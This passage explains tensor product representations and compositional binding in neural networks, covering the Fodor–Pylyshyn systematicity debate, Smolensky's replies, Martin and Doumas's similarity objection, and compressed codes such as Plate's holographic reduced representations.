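The freedom to choose W brings the opposite danger from rigidity. Consider an additive factorisation, a representation that is a sum of one vector per binding, with no requirement that "cats" be encoded alike as subject and as object. Write v(f, r) for the vector of filler f in role r, and let these vectors be entirely unrelated. Now suppose that an analyst gives the fillers linearly independent vectors and does the same for the roles. Each filler f then has an unbinding vector w_f, just as each role r has an unbinding vector u_r. For a structure with grid z, the number w_fᵀ z u_r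 is 1 if the structure contains the binding of f to r and 0 if it doesn't. The matrix W can therefore be the one that computes

W(z) = Σ (w_fᵀ z u_r) v(f, r)

with the sum running over every filler and every role. It looks up the right vectors and adds them, whatever they are. The simplest case is a grid in which every filler and every role has its own unit. Each cell is then one binding, and the columns of W are just the vectors v(f, r). So a perfect fit of this kind is evidence that the representation is an exact sum, and it is no evidence at all that the network uses one code for "cats" in different positions.

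The shared filler vector has force only when the fillers outnumber the dimensions of their space. For a given role r, the formula amounts to v(f, r) = W_r f, where W_r is a matrix that depends on the role. Any weighted sum that holds among the filler vectors must therefore hold among their bindings in every role. If the vectors satisfy king − man + woman = queen, then

v(king, subject) − v(man, subject) + v(woman, subject) = v(queen, subject)

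and the same equation holds with "object" in place of "subject". For 50,000 words in 512 dimensions there are at least 49,488 independent relations of this sort, and all of them have to hold in every role. With 50,000 independent vectors there are none.

These relations also make prediction possible. If the vector for "hedgehog" is a weighted sum of the vectors of words that have appeared as objects, the formula determines the vector for hedgehog-as-object, even though "hedgehog" has never appeared in that role. If the vector for "hedgehog" is linearly independent of those vectors, the formula does not constrain hedgehog-as-object at all.

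Even with few filler dimensions, the condition is weaker than "encoded alike" suggests. When the roles are independent and W is free, the matrices W_subject and W_object can be quite different, so the encoding of "cats" as subject may not resemble its encoding as object. Only the relations between words carry over from one role to the other. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* gives a demanding definition of compositionality, under which a system that interprets "Jo loves Sam" and "Sam loves Jo" must use the same representations of the three words and the two argument roles, and the same function for combining them. A linearly transformed TPR with independent fillers technically meets this definition because its formula contains a single vector for Jo, but W can make the encodings of Jo as subject and as object completely unrelated.

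McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models store a separate vector for every binding, because doing so would take a lot of space. They get more direct evidence from bindings they withheld when fitting the formula.

### Idioms, coffee and blurred edges

A strict TPR can represent idioms, although Sun and colleagues give them as a case it can't handle, since the meaning of an idiom doesn't follow from its parts. If the vector encodes the arrangement of words in "he kicked the bucket", then "kicked" is the verb and "the bucket" is the object, as in any other sentence, and a later layer can translate the result into "he died". If the vector encodes the meaning, an analyst can enter "kicked the bucket" in the vocabulary as one filler. All four conditions hold in both cases. Idioms are a counterexample to the narrower claim that the meaning of a sentence is a sum of bindings of the ordinary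 meanings of its words.

"She pulled some important strings" is harder. "Important" modifies only "strings", so "strings" needs its own filler, meaning something like "connections". An analyst can give "strings" a separate vocabulary entry for each sense, which keeps all four conditions. A single entry could instead have a vector that changes with the verb, but then the filler no longer has one shared vector. Separate entries add little to the vocabulary for a handful of idioms, but if most words shift a little with most contexts, the vocabulary starts to turn into a list of bindings.

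Smolensky raised this kind of context dependence in the late 1980s, in a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. His example is the pattern for "cup with coffee" over features such as "hot liquid", "burnt odour", "porcelain curved surface" and "brown liquid contacting porcelain". Subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee leaves a representation of coffee as found in a cup, since it includes "brown liquid contacting porcelain". Starting with a can of coffee would leave a different pattern. The two parts sum exactly to the original pattern because the subtraction defines the second part as the remainder. The example is therefore an additive factorisation, but it fails the fourth condition because "coffee" has one vector in the cup and another in the can.

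Another choice of roles removes part of the problem. "Brown liquid contacting porcelain" combines a feature of the coffee with a feature of the container, which is the kind of conjunction that binding units represent. If the container supplies the role, coffee-in-a-cup and coffee-in-a-can have different patterns but the same filler. Smolensky interprets a model by McClelland and Kawamoto this way. The model determines which part each noun plays in a sentence. Each role pairs a verb with a part, such as the agent of "loves" or the instrument of "eat", so the role vector already includes the context.

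Coffee in a can is usually dry powder, and combining "hot liquid" with the features of a can doesn't produce powder. A matrix for the role "in a can" could make that change, but the same matrix has to apply to canned tomatoes, which stay wet. If the filler vectors are linearly independent, the matrix can map each one to whatever vector the analyst chooses. If hundreds of foods share a space of a few dozen features, the matrix has too few entries to fit every exception, and a poor fit would be evidence that "coffee" has more than one code.

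An analyst can always make the exact sum hold by changing the roles. In the extreme case, there is one role, "the whole", and each complete sentence is a filler, so any set of vectors is a TPR. The four conditions are therefore informative only if the analyst chooses the fillers, the roles and the number of dimensions beforehand, because otherwise the conditions cannot fail.

Scenes with unclear boundaries put pressure on the independence of roles. Suppose that the roles are the objects in an image and the fillers are the features of its patches. Greff and colleagues point out that role vectors which are not simple slots can encode uncertainty about how the objects separate. A grey patch where a cat lies on a blanket might have a role halfway between the two:

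grey ⊗ (½ cat + ½ blanket) = ½ (grey ⊗ cat) + ½ (grey ⊗ blanket)

Suppose "grey" is bound to a weighted sum of the cat and blanket roles. The representation is still an exact sum, and "grey" has its usual vector, but no unbinding vector can isolate the new role because it depends linearly on the other two. Unbinding "cat" returns half of grey along with the cat's other features, and it would return the same if the cat and the blanket were both faintly grey. The code is therefore the same whether one of them is grey or both are partly grey. A mixture of fillers in one role behaves in much the same way. As an example of a departure from the strict form, Sun and colleagues cite the consonants that French speakers pronounce between certain words, which one analysis treats as weighted mixtures. Such a mixture is a point in the filler space but is not in the vocabulary.

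### The fuzzy cactus and the fuzzy penguin

Martin and Doumas (2019), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, make an objection that would apply even if all four conditions held. They consider the phrases "fuzzy cactus" and "fuzzy penguin", in which "fuzzy" is the role and the noun is its filler. Both describe fuzzy things, so the two ought to resemble each other. But the overlap of two bindings is, as before, the product of the filler and role overlaps. With vectors of length 1,

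fuzzy(cactus) · fuzzy(penguin) = (cactus · penguin)(fuzzy · fuzzy) ≈ 0 × 1 = 0

since cacti and penguins have almost nothing in common. Their simulation gave this result: the similarity of the two tensor products depended on the similarity of the nouns and was close to zero. In two experiments with people, by contrast, participants judged things that shared a role to be similar, even when they had judged the same things dissimilar in isolation. Martin and Doumas conclude that a system that binds by multiplication can't approximate the way human minds represent such combinations, and they describe a different mechanism that keeps a role and its argument independent.

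With vectors of length 1, binding two nouns to the same role doesn't change their similarity, whatever the nouns are. People in the experiments rated two nouns as more similar when they shared a role, so better noun vectors wouldn't remove the mismatch. This objection is decisive if human judgements of similarity measure the overlap between whole codes and those codes are single tensor products.

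Nothing in Smolensky's definition says that they do, however, and unbinding gives access to the parts separately. Let cactus be (1, 0), penguin (0, 1) and fuzzy (1, 2):

```
fuzzy(cactus)     fuzzy(penguin)
    1  2               0  0
    0  0               1  2
```

The grids have no active cell in common, yet unbinding with the noun's vector returns (1, 2) from each. Adding the two rows also gives (1, 2) in both cases, without knowing the noun, so a fixed set of weights can classify both phrases as fuzzy. *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup* describes role-filler independence as the ability to bind arbitrary things to roles while preserving the identity of both, and a TPR with independent vectors has that ability. Martin and Doumas also require that a shared role make the codes themselves similar.

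Their requirement matters for learning. Suppose a unit starts with weights of zero and learns from "fuzzy cactus" alone that fuzzy things are soft. The usual learning rules change a weight in proportion to the activity of its input, so only the weights from the cactus row change, and the unit's response to "fuzzy penguin" stays at zero. Weights that add up the rows exist, but this training doesn't find them. The reply from unbinding therefore shows that the information is there, but leaves open whether a network will learn to use it on a novel binding.

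A designer can restore the overlap by including "fuzzy" a second time, as the filler of a role such as "property mentioned", with its own block of units. Smolensky's scheme permits this because the same symbol can be a role in one binding and a filler in another. The first binding then contributes 0 to the overlap between the two phrases and the second contributes 1. Each code has a squared length of 2, so their cosine similarity rises from 0 to ½. All four conditions still hold. The original binding remains necessary because a list of properties alone does not solve the binding problem. Plate had pursued a similar aim in *Estimating analogical similarity by dot-products of Holographic Reduced Representations*, using codes that keep nested structures in a compact form. Plate wanted to search a large memory for analogies with little computation, and designed the codes so that the dot product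 of two vectors would reflect how alike the underlying structures are.

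## Whether the parts of a tensor product count as constituents

Unbinding recovers "cats" from the vector for "cats chase dogs", but that doesn't show that "cats" was already a part of the vector. A reader can point to the word in the printed sentence, but the binding units of a tensor product hold only a sum of products, and often no group of them holds the pattern for "cats". Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued since the late 1980s over whether such a vector has constituents. If it has constituents that a network can use, networks may offer a theory of mind that differs from the symbolic one. If it has none, networks may be unable to explain the flexibility of thought except by imitating a symbol-processing machine.

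### Why thought seems to need constituents

Fodor and Pylyshyn call a theory of mind classical if it holds that mental representations have parts, that the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement, and that mental processes respond to that arrangement. A single rule can then turn anything of the form "P and Q" into P. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that draw this inference. The classical machine writes expressions on a tape, where the string "A&B" contains the string "A". The network has a node labelled "A&B" connected to a node labelled "A". The node has no parts even though its label does, and changing the labels wouldn't affect how the network runs.

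In *Systematicity and Conceptual Pluralism*, Martínez-Manrique divides Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument into an empirical, an explanatory and a definitional claim, which together lead to a dilemma. The empirical claim is that thought is systematic, so anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's mat is on Granny's cat. Native speakers are never in that position. Fodor and Pylyshyn find the same pattern in inference. People who can infer that John went to the store from a sentence that lists him among two or four people who went can also infer it when the sentence lists three.

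They explain this by supposing that the two thoughts about John and the girl consist of the same parts in different arrangements, so a mind that can build one can build the other. They know of no other explanation. They use "part" to mean something present in the whole, as "A" is present in "A&B".

Fodor and Pylyshyn describe networks whose representations have no constituents. The only basic relation between nodes is that one excites or inhibits another, so having a node for one thought doesn't require having a node for any other. A mind could then have any collection of thoughts, and it could be able to infer P from "P and Q" only if it learned the premise on a Tuesday. A modeller could adopt the policy of adding a node for "the girl loves John" whenever there is one for "John loves the girl". Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that a theory has to specify a mechanism that enforces this policy, and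 that classical architecture is the only known one.

*Systematicity redux* (2009) states the resulting dilemma in terms of a "language of thought", a system of mental symbols with sentence-like structure. A network theory is inadequate as a theory of the mind if it can't explain systematicity, and it is no alternative to the symbolic theory if it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks as an account of how a brain might run a symbolic program.

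Their picture of networks was open to dispute even then. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected that the argument assumes connectionists, who model the mind with networks, avoid structured representations, when several had already tried to build them. The more important question is what a network with such representations could do.

### Processing a structure without taking it apart

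Fodor and Pylyshyn compared accepting structured representations but allowing only associations between them to "having the can but not the opener". Smolensky replied that tensor products supply the structure and that ordinary connection weights can process all the constituents at once without extracting any of them.

A small example shows how. Let cats = (1, 0) and dogs = (0, 1) as before, but now let subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1):

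```
"cats chase dogs"     "dogs chase cats"
     1   1                 1  -1
     1  -1                 1   1
```

A network can turn either sentence into the other by reversing the sign of the right-hand column. The same operation exchanges subject and object for any two words, in a vocabulary of any size. It does this without producing the vector for cats or the vector for dogs. Yet it is sensitive to structure in the sense that matters to Fodor and Pylyshyn, because it acts on the roles regardless of what fills them. Legendre and colleagues used a matrix that does the same on a larger scale to turn passive sentences into logical form.

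### Present in the whole, or only recoverable from it

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin deny that the parts of a tensor product are constituents in the sense the argument needs. They hold that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if a token (an actual occurrence) of the first occurs whenever a token of the second does. The words in a printed sentence meet this condition, but the pattern for cats, (1, 0), does not, because the columns of the grid for "cats chase dogs" are (1, 1) and (1, −1).

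Unbinding would create a token of "cats", but only as an effect of the grid, and only if the network carried out that step. Smolensky claimed that the network can skip it. Fodor and McLaughlin argue that the constituents then can't cause anything, because they don't occur. The classical explanation of systematicity relies on shared constituents that drive the mental processes, so Smolensky can't use it.

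In a footnote to the 1988 paper, Fodor and Pylyshyn described how a brain could encode complex expressions. The state for "P and Q" consists of the state for P and the state for Q in some fixed physical relation, and the same rule applies within P and Q. Smolensky's formula for trees, s = p ⊗ r₀ + q ⊗ r₁, has the same recursive form, but p and q do not occur separately in s.

This difference probably can't explain much about behaviour. If the roles are slots, the pattern for cats fills the first column whenever the sentence is present, so the grid passes the test. But networks of linear units behave identically with slots and with independent distributed roles. Two such networks would be equally systematic, though only the one with slots has classical constituents. Fodor and Pylyshyn insist that their theory constrains the physical form of symbols, so for them the two networks are different,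 but that difference doesn't explain why one rather than the other would be systematic.

The claim that the parts can't be causes is also open to doubt. Suppose that a later unit takes a weighted sum of the grid's cells as its input. That input is the sum of a contribution from cats-as-subject and a contribution from dogs-as-object. Replacing cats with foxes changes it by exactly the difference between the two subjects' contributions and leaves the contribution from dogs unchanged. On accounts of causation that count something as a cause if changing it alone would change the effect, the binding of cats to the subject role is a cause. Researchers rely on this standard when they edit one constituent inside a trained network and observe how the output changes. Hadley likewise argues that constituents can be causally effective in both kinds of architecture.

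Fodor and McLaughlin have a point about single states, however. The grid for "cats chase dogs" is the sum of two bindings, but it is also the sum of countless other pairs of grids, and the grid alone does not determine which division is correct. The reason to divide it into cats-as-subject and dogs-as-object comes from the other sentences the system can represent and the weights that process them. A reader can find the words in a single printed sentence, but a tensor product has constituents only relative to a code that a network uses.

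In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, the philosopher Timothy van Gelder distinguished two styles of compositionality that people in this dispute tend to conflate. In concatenative compositionality, which classical theories require, the whole contains tokens of its parts. Functional compositionality requires only reliable general procedures for building the whole from its parts and for recovering the parts from the whole. Van Gelder concluded that network representations can be compositional without being classical.

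Gödel numbering, which mathematical logic uses to turn formulas into numbers, is functional without being concatenative. For example, we can number the words cats, chase and dogs as 1, 2 and 3, and use these numbers as exponents of successive primes. "Cats chase dogs" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250, and "dogs chase cats" becomes 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360. Every whole number greater than 1 has only one factorisation into primes, so the sentence can be recovered from its code, though no part of the numeral 2,250 stands for cats.

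This example also shows that functional compositionality is too weak to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. To exchange subject and object in a Gödel number, a machine has to factorise it, which amounts to extracting the parts. In the tensor product, a fixed change of sign makes the exchange, and a weighted sum can retrieve any binding. Smolensky's reply therefore depends on the parts being this easy to access, not just recoverable.

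Some writers doubted that the distinction mattered to the argument. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* (1991) agrees with the critics that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but maintains that its conclusion survives the counterexamples offered by Smolensky, van Gelder and David Chalmers. Phillips (1994), in *Connectionism and Systematicity*, argues that the critical issue lies elsewhere and that standard networks, as researchers then used them, could not show strong systematicity.

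### Permitted or guaranteed

Fodor and McLaughlin's other objection would apply even if tensor products had genuine constituents. A designer can wire a network so that it can represent "John loves the girl" if and only if it can represent "the girl loves John", but could just as well wire it to pair "John loves the girl" with some unrelated sentence. Fodor and McLaughlin hold that systematicity is a law about minds, so a theory has to show why it must occur, not only that a network can have it.

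The small grid supports them, because a network can use the tensor product code without treating every filler alike. If a network reverses the sign of the top right cell but not the one below it, the cats row gets the object vector and the dogs row keeps it. The output for "cats chase dogs" then has two objects and no subject. This network uses the same code as the systematic one and differs from it in a single weight. A layer that maps the four cells to four new ones has 16 weights, but only four free numbers if it must treat every filler alike. With 512 filler dimensions and 20 roles, a full layer has 104,857,600 weights, and a layer that treats fillers alike has 400 free numbers.

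But tensor products do rule out the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind if words greatly outnumber dimensions and the processing is linear. When one filler vector is a weighted sum of others, the layer's output for it is the same weighted sum of their outputs, so a layer that is right for 512 words with linearly independent vectors as objects is right for all 50,000. It could still fail on a large block of words, but not on one word alone if that word is a weighted sum of words it gets right. This is the type of mechanism Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for in 1988, though a designer has to choose the number of dimensions and the linear processing.

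Kenneth Aizawa, a philosopher who has written extensively on this debate, pointed out that classical theories face the same difficulty. Here is a grammar with proper constituents:

```
sentence      →  subject-noun  loves  object-noun
subject-noun  →  John
object-noun   →  the girl
```

A mind that used this grammar would build its thoughts out of parts and could process them according to their form, as a classical theory requires, but it could think that John loves the girl without being able to think that the girl loves John. To rule out such a mind, a classicist has to add the assumption that subjects and objects come from a single class of nouns. Fodor and Pylyshyn assume this when they explain why "the girl loves John" must be a sentence, since they put "John" and "the girl" in the same class. In a footnote they cite evidence from Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage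 of treating subjects and objects as different kinds of phrase. This supports the assumption, but the need for evidence shows that the assumption doesn't follow from having constituents.

Aizawa compared explanations of systematicity to explanations in astronomy. Mercury and Venus always appear close to the sun. Ptolemy's system, in which the planets circle the earth, can reproduce this only by adding that the centres of their epicycles stay in line with the sun. In Copernicus's system it follows from the layout, because their orbits lie inside the earth's. By that standard, neither classicism nor connectionism explains systematicity, since each has to assume the fact it is meant to explain. Hadley reaches a related conclusion about whether either architecture makes systematicity necessary as a matter of natural law. In one sense neither does, and in the sense in which classical architectures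 do, some networks do too.

This defeats the argument that only classical theories can explain systematicity, but it doesn't show that the two extra assumptions are equally natural. A grammar with one class of nouns is shorter than a grammar with two, so a learner that prefers short grammars would end up systematic. The 400 shared numbers are likewise a far shorter description than 100 million separate weights. Whether training leads a network to the shorter description depends on the data and the learning rule, and participants in the 1990s debate couldn't settle that question by analysing architectures.

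### Smolensky's later answer

Smolensky gave his fullest reply in the mid-1990s. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, summarises his position as the view that mental representations are vectors of activity, that these vectors encode classical trees, and that the structure of the trees explains how concepts combine. Smolensky thus granted that symbols don't act as separate causes in the network, but held that they explain which function the network computes.

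Each matrix that operates on trees combines a small matrix, which rearranges the top of the tree, with an identity part that copies the rest, so it treats phrases of any length the same way. Explaining why requires mentioning trees and subtrees, even though the network only multiplies and adds.

The same construction answers another of Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaints. They argued that adding memory to a computer leaves its program unchanged, whereas adding units to a network changes its connections and therefore the machine itself. In Smolensky's scheme, extra units for deeper trees enlarge only the identity part, and the small matrix stays the same. But this works because Smolensky chose weights of that form. An unrestricted weight matrix can treat a phrase differently at each depth, so Fodor and McLaughlin's objection about wiring still applies.

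Fodor was unpersuaded in a 1997 article subtitled *Why Smolensky's Solution Still Doesn't Work*. He argued that trees a vector merely encodes are not themselves in the head, so it is unclear how their structure could explain what happens there. If the trees are in the head, the network implements a classical theory. The reply is that explanations often cite structures that aren't separate causes. An engineer can explain why a calculator prints 12 by saying that it multiplied 3 by 4, without claiming that the numbers themselves move electrons. But a classicist could accept that reply and regard the calculator as a typical case of implementation. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reported that no major supporter of the classical view had conceded in print that networks had explained systematicity without being classical.

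### How systematic thought is

These arguments all assume that thought is systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that nobody could plausibly deny this for language. They were more cautious about animals without language, but were "prepared to bet" that they are systematic too. An unsystematic animal might learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but be unable to learn the reverse. They allowed for exceptions such as the shape of a predator, which an animal may recognise as a whole. They also conceded that it is uncertain how systematic natural languages are. For example, knowing that "the man kicked the bucket" can mean that he died doesn't help someone understand "the man kicked over the bucket".

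Some everyday sentences can't be meaningfully reversed. "The lecture lasted an hour" makes sense, but "an hour lasted the lecture" doesn't express a thought. A defender of systematicity can reasonably reply that "lecture" and "hour" belong to different kinds here, and that systematicity covers only rearrangements that put a part of the right kind in each position. This reply weakens the premise. If the only test of whether two parts are of the same kind is whether they can trade places, the premise is true by definition and leaves a theory nothing to explain. The premise regains its content when the kinds are identified independently, for example by a grammar that linguists have established from other sentences.

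Inference is less uniform than Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples suggest. They predicted that people would perform similarly on inferences of the same logical type, apart from differences in complexity. In a task the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, people see four cards and choose which to turn over to check a rule of the form "if P then Q". Most choose wrongly when the rule is about letters and numbers, but correctly when a rule of the same logical form says that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age. Classicists can attribute the errors to limits on attention or memory, as Fodor and Pylyshyn do for hard sentences such as "the man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The more they have to appeal to such limits, the less systematicity alone can be used to choose between architectures.

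*Systematicity redux* defends the premise that thought is systematic against critics who deny it. The premise seems secure for simple cases such as "John loves the girl", and a theory that made the ability to think this independent of the ability to think "the girl loves John" would be wrong. Thought in general is systematic to a degree, which fits a system whose code is partly shared between contexts at least as well as it fits one with perfectly interchangeable symbols. Tests of present-day networks assess the systematicity of behaviour and of representations separately, as Vegner and colleagues describe.

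### Three views of what symbols are for

The status of the constituents is unsettled, which leaves room for three views of how a network relates to a symbolic account of the same mind. Smolensky (1988) defines these views in the reply to commentators in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*.

Eliminativists hold that symbolic accounts have no systematic relation to what goes on in the network, and that science can discard them. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, defend a conditional version of this view about beliefs. Ordinary psychology treats each belief as a distinct state that can lead to an action by itself. In the kind of network they consider, the same weights store everything the network has learned, so no separate part corresponds to one belief. If human minds work like that, they argue, there are no beliefs of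 the ordinary kind. Fodor and McLaughlin also start from the premise that nothing in the network corresponds to a separate part, but they conclude that the network is the wrong theory of the mind.

Implementationalism is the view that the symbolic account is exactly right and the network is the machinery that runs it, as a computer runs a program. Fodor and Pylyshyn were content with this role for networks. Some network researchers also adopted this view. Dana Ballard called connectionism "the implementational approach", and David Touretzky built BoltzCONS, a network that reproduced the list operations of the programming language Lisp.

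Smolensky's own position is limitivism, the view that symbolic accounts are approximately true of a network, for reasons derivable from the network's equations, and become exact only in a limit. The analogy is to physics, where Newton's laws follow approximately from quantum theory for large, slow bodies and remain the best explanation of most of what such bodies do. Smolensky lists several limits for networks: the number of units, the strength of their connections, or the learning or settling time grows without bound, or the overlap between stored vectors shrinks to zero. Touretzky had raised the case of a thermostat that bounces on and off when the temperature crosses its setting. A limitivist would write equations for the bouncing and derive from them that the rule "heat when it's cold" holds approximately. The equations would also predict how long the bouncing obscures the rule, and that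 the rule fails if the temperature swings too fast.

Smolensky complained that readers overlooked this middle position. Touretzky read the paper as eliminativism, and another commentator, Hanson, read it as a strong form of implementationalism. Smolensky's classification also includes a revisionist view, in which network research corrects the symbolic theory and the corrected theory is exact.

Strict tensor products don't fit neatly into limitivism. When the role vectors are independent and the weights have the right form, the network computes the symbolic function exactly with a finite number of units, not just in a limit. But symbols don't describe how the network computes it. A symbolic program would take a passive sentence apart step by step, while Legendre and colleagues' network does one multiplication.

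Limitivism fits better when the roles outnumber the dimensions. The overlap between random role vectors shrinks as dimensions are added but reaches zero only in the limit. With finitely many dimensions, every recovered filler contains traces of the others. The symbolic description can still be right about which word was the subject if the traces are small.

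## Compressed bindings that recover their parts approximately

Compressed codes avoid the growth of tensor products with depth by storing the sum of bindings in a fixed-length vector. They keep the fixed vocabulary and the single vector per filler, but the recovered fillers are noisy.

The best-known compressed code comes from the computer scientist Tony Plate, who wanted the vector for a phrase to be no longer than the vector for a word, so that a phrase could take a word's place inside a larger structure. Geoffrey Hinton had proposed such "reduced descriptions" but no way to compute them. Plate's *Holographic Reduced Representations* (1995) introduced a method, named after holographic storage, which works on similar principles.

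### Folding the grid into a vector

Plate's binding operation is circular convolution, written f ⊛ r, which adds up the cells of the tensor product along its diagonals. If rows and columns are numbered from 0, the cell in row *i* and column *j* goes into entry *i* + *j* of the result, and the numbering wraps round to 0 after the last entry. For f = (1, 2, 3) and r = (1, 0, 2):

```
 f ⊗ r            f ⊛ r
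1  0  2           entry 0:  1 + 4 + 0 = 5
2  0  4           entry 1:  0 + 2 + 6 = 8
3  0  6           entry 2:  2 + 0 + 3 = 5
```

Nine numbers become three, so the binding is as long as the filler. The code for a whole structure is still the sum of its bindings, so it has the same length.

To unbind, Plate convolves the sum with an altered copy of the role vector, r\*, which keeps the first entry in place and reverses the order of the others. Convolution follows the ordinary rules of multiplication, and the vector (1, 0, 0, …) plays the part of the number 1. Therefore

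r\* ⊛ (f ⊛ r) = f ⊛ (r\* ⊛ r)

and this is close to f if r\* ⊛ r is close to (1, 0, 0, …). The first entry of r\* ⊛ r is the squared length of r. Each other entry is a sum of products of different entries of r. If the *n* entries of r are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/*n*, the first entry is close to 1 and the rest are typically about 1/√*n*.

Together, those *n* − 1 small entries produce a noise vector about as long as the filler, even if the vector holds only one binding. An exact inverse usually exists, but Plate shows that it tends to magnify the noise from any other bindings in the sum. The exception is a class of vectors that Plate calls unitary, for which r\* is already the exact inverse.

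### Cleaning up a noisy filler

This much noise is tolerable because it points in a random direction. In 512 dimensions, its overlap with any wrong word is only about 0.06, while the correct word scores about 1. Plate therefore adds a clean-up memory, which stores every vector the system can produce and returns the one closest to the noisy vector. The strict condition that fillers come from a finite vocabulary supplies the list of candidates.

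This arrangement has a drawback with nested structures. Plate encoded "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" in 512 dimensions, with the code for "Mark ate the fish" as one of the fillers. A single unbinding step for "the eater in the thing caused" gave Mark a score of 0.27 and the runner-up, Paul, 0.23. The scores are close partly because the vectors for people share features. Plate could also extract the embedded sentence, clean it up, and then unbind its eater, which gave Mark 0.62 and the runner-up 0.47. But this works only if the clean-up memory already contains "Mark ate the fish" as a unit. For a new sentence, the system must either store the whole sentence first or use the noisier answer.

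Convolution also gives the same result in either order, so "the agent of the object" and "the object of the agent" become the same role. Plate avoids this by giving each verb its own agent and object vectors, or by shuffling the entries of the two factors differently before convolving them.

### How many bindings fit

Every binding added to the sum contributes more noise when a role is unbound. For random vectors, Plate's variances imply that a wrong word scores 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about

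√((*k* + 1) / *n*)

for *k* bindings in *n* dimensions. A retrieval goes wrong when the luckiest wrong word in the vocabulary beats the correct one. The table gives the typical highest score among 1,023 wrong words, to compare with the correct word's average of 1:

| Dimensions | Bindings | Standard deviation of a wrong score | Highest of 1,023 wrong scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
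| 512 | 12 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 512 | 50 | 0.32 | 1.02 |
| 2,048 | 50 | 0.16 | 0.51 |

With three bindings in 512 dimensions, errors are extremely rare. With 50, the best wrong word does as well as the right one, and four times as many dimensions halve the noise again. Plate fitted a formula for the dimensions needed:

*n* ≈ 4.5 (*k* + 0.7) ln(*m* / 30*q*⁴)

Here *m* is the size of the vocabulary and *q* is the chance of making any mistake when checking every possible pair of words against the sum. For a 1% chance of error, storing three pairs takes about 365 dimensions with a vocabulary of 1,024 words and about 480 with a million words. The required dimension therefore grows much more slowly with the size of the vocabulary than with the number of bindings.

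For a flat sentence, a compressed binding is only modestly smaller than a strict TPR, because three slots of 512 entries hold a subject, a verb and an object exactly in 1,536 numbers. Compression is more useful when there are many possible roles or when structures nest.

### Multiplying entry by entry

Ross Gayler's multiply-add-permute code and Pentti Kanerva's binary spatter codes, both from the 1990s, use simpler operations. In the basic version of Gayler's code, every entry of a word or role vector is +1 or −1, and binding multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. This keeps only the main diagonal of the tensor product. Multiplying by the role again undoes the binding exactly, because each entry of the role squares to 1. All the noise therefore comes from the other bindings in the sum.

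The same property causes trouble in nested structures, because binding a word to "subject" twice, for the subject of a subject clause, returns the plain word. Gayler's third operation, a fixed reordering of the entries, prevents this by marking how deeply a vector is nested. Kanerva's vectors contain 0s and 1s, and he binds them with exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. If 0 stands for +1 and 1 for −1, XOR is the same as Gayler's multiplication. Kanerva combines bindings by majority vote at each entry, so the result is again a string of bits.

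Researchers call such codes vector symbolic architectures. Stewart and Eliasmith, in *Compositionality and Biologically Plausible Models*, regard the codes' imprecision as an advantage for a theory of the mind. People make gradually more errors as sentences get more complex, rather than failing suddenly at some limit. A classical theory has to attribute this to limits on memory or attention, whereas a lossy code predicts it. A noisy brain running an exact code would also fail gradually, so this is weak evidence for compression. Stewart and Eliasmith also point out that some of these codes contain no explicit constituents, so a network that uses them would not be implementing a classical system in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense.

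### Compression as a fixed matrix

Each entry of f ⊛ r is a sum of cells of f ⊗ r, so some fixed matrix C turns one into the other. For 512 dimensions, C has 512 rows and 262,144 columns, with a single 1 in each column. Because C is the same for every binding, it moves outside the sum:

Σᵢ (fᵢ ⊛ rᵢ) = C(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ)

A holographic code is therefore a linearly transformed TPR, with W = C and b = 0. Gayler's code has the same form, with a matrix that picks out the diagonal cells, as does any code in which each entry of a binding is a weighted sum of products of one filler entry and one role entry. Kanerva's majority vote adds a rounding step that no matrix can perform. Haley and Smolensky (2020) allow for such steps in *Invertible Tree Embeddings using a Cryptographic Role Embedding Scheme*. Citing a 2006 chapter by Smolensky and Bruce Tesar, they state that Plate's code and several others are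 special cases of TPRs "up to elementwise nonlinear squashing".

The formula that McCoy and colleagues fit to a trained network's vectors allows any W, including one that discards most of the grid. A good fit therefore doesn't show whether the network stores full tensor products or holographic codes. The two differ in how reliably later layers can recover a filler when a structure has many parts.

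Like the strict scheme, compressed codes can represent novel bindings, because convolution can bind any known filler to any known role. To recover the filler, the system needs only to have it stored in clean-up memory.

### Trees without a place for every position

Haley and Smolensky instead save units by using far fewer role dimensions than there are roles, while keeping the full grid. They probe with the role vector itself, as Smolensky did in 1990, and choose the vocabulary item most similar to the result. With random fillers of 100 entries and vocabularies of up to 50,000, generally fewer than 1% of retrievals failed when there were fewer than two bindings per role dimension. At two bindings per role dimension, the noise vector is longer than the filler, but it is spread over 100 filler dimensions, so its overlap with any one wrong word is typically about 0.14.

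Parse trees have too many possible positions for a system to store a random role vector for each. Haley and Smolensky write the path to a position as a string of bits and pass it through a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles any input in a fixed but unpredictable way. The output supplies the random numbers for the role vector. The same position always produces the same vector, so the system can compute it when needed.

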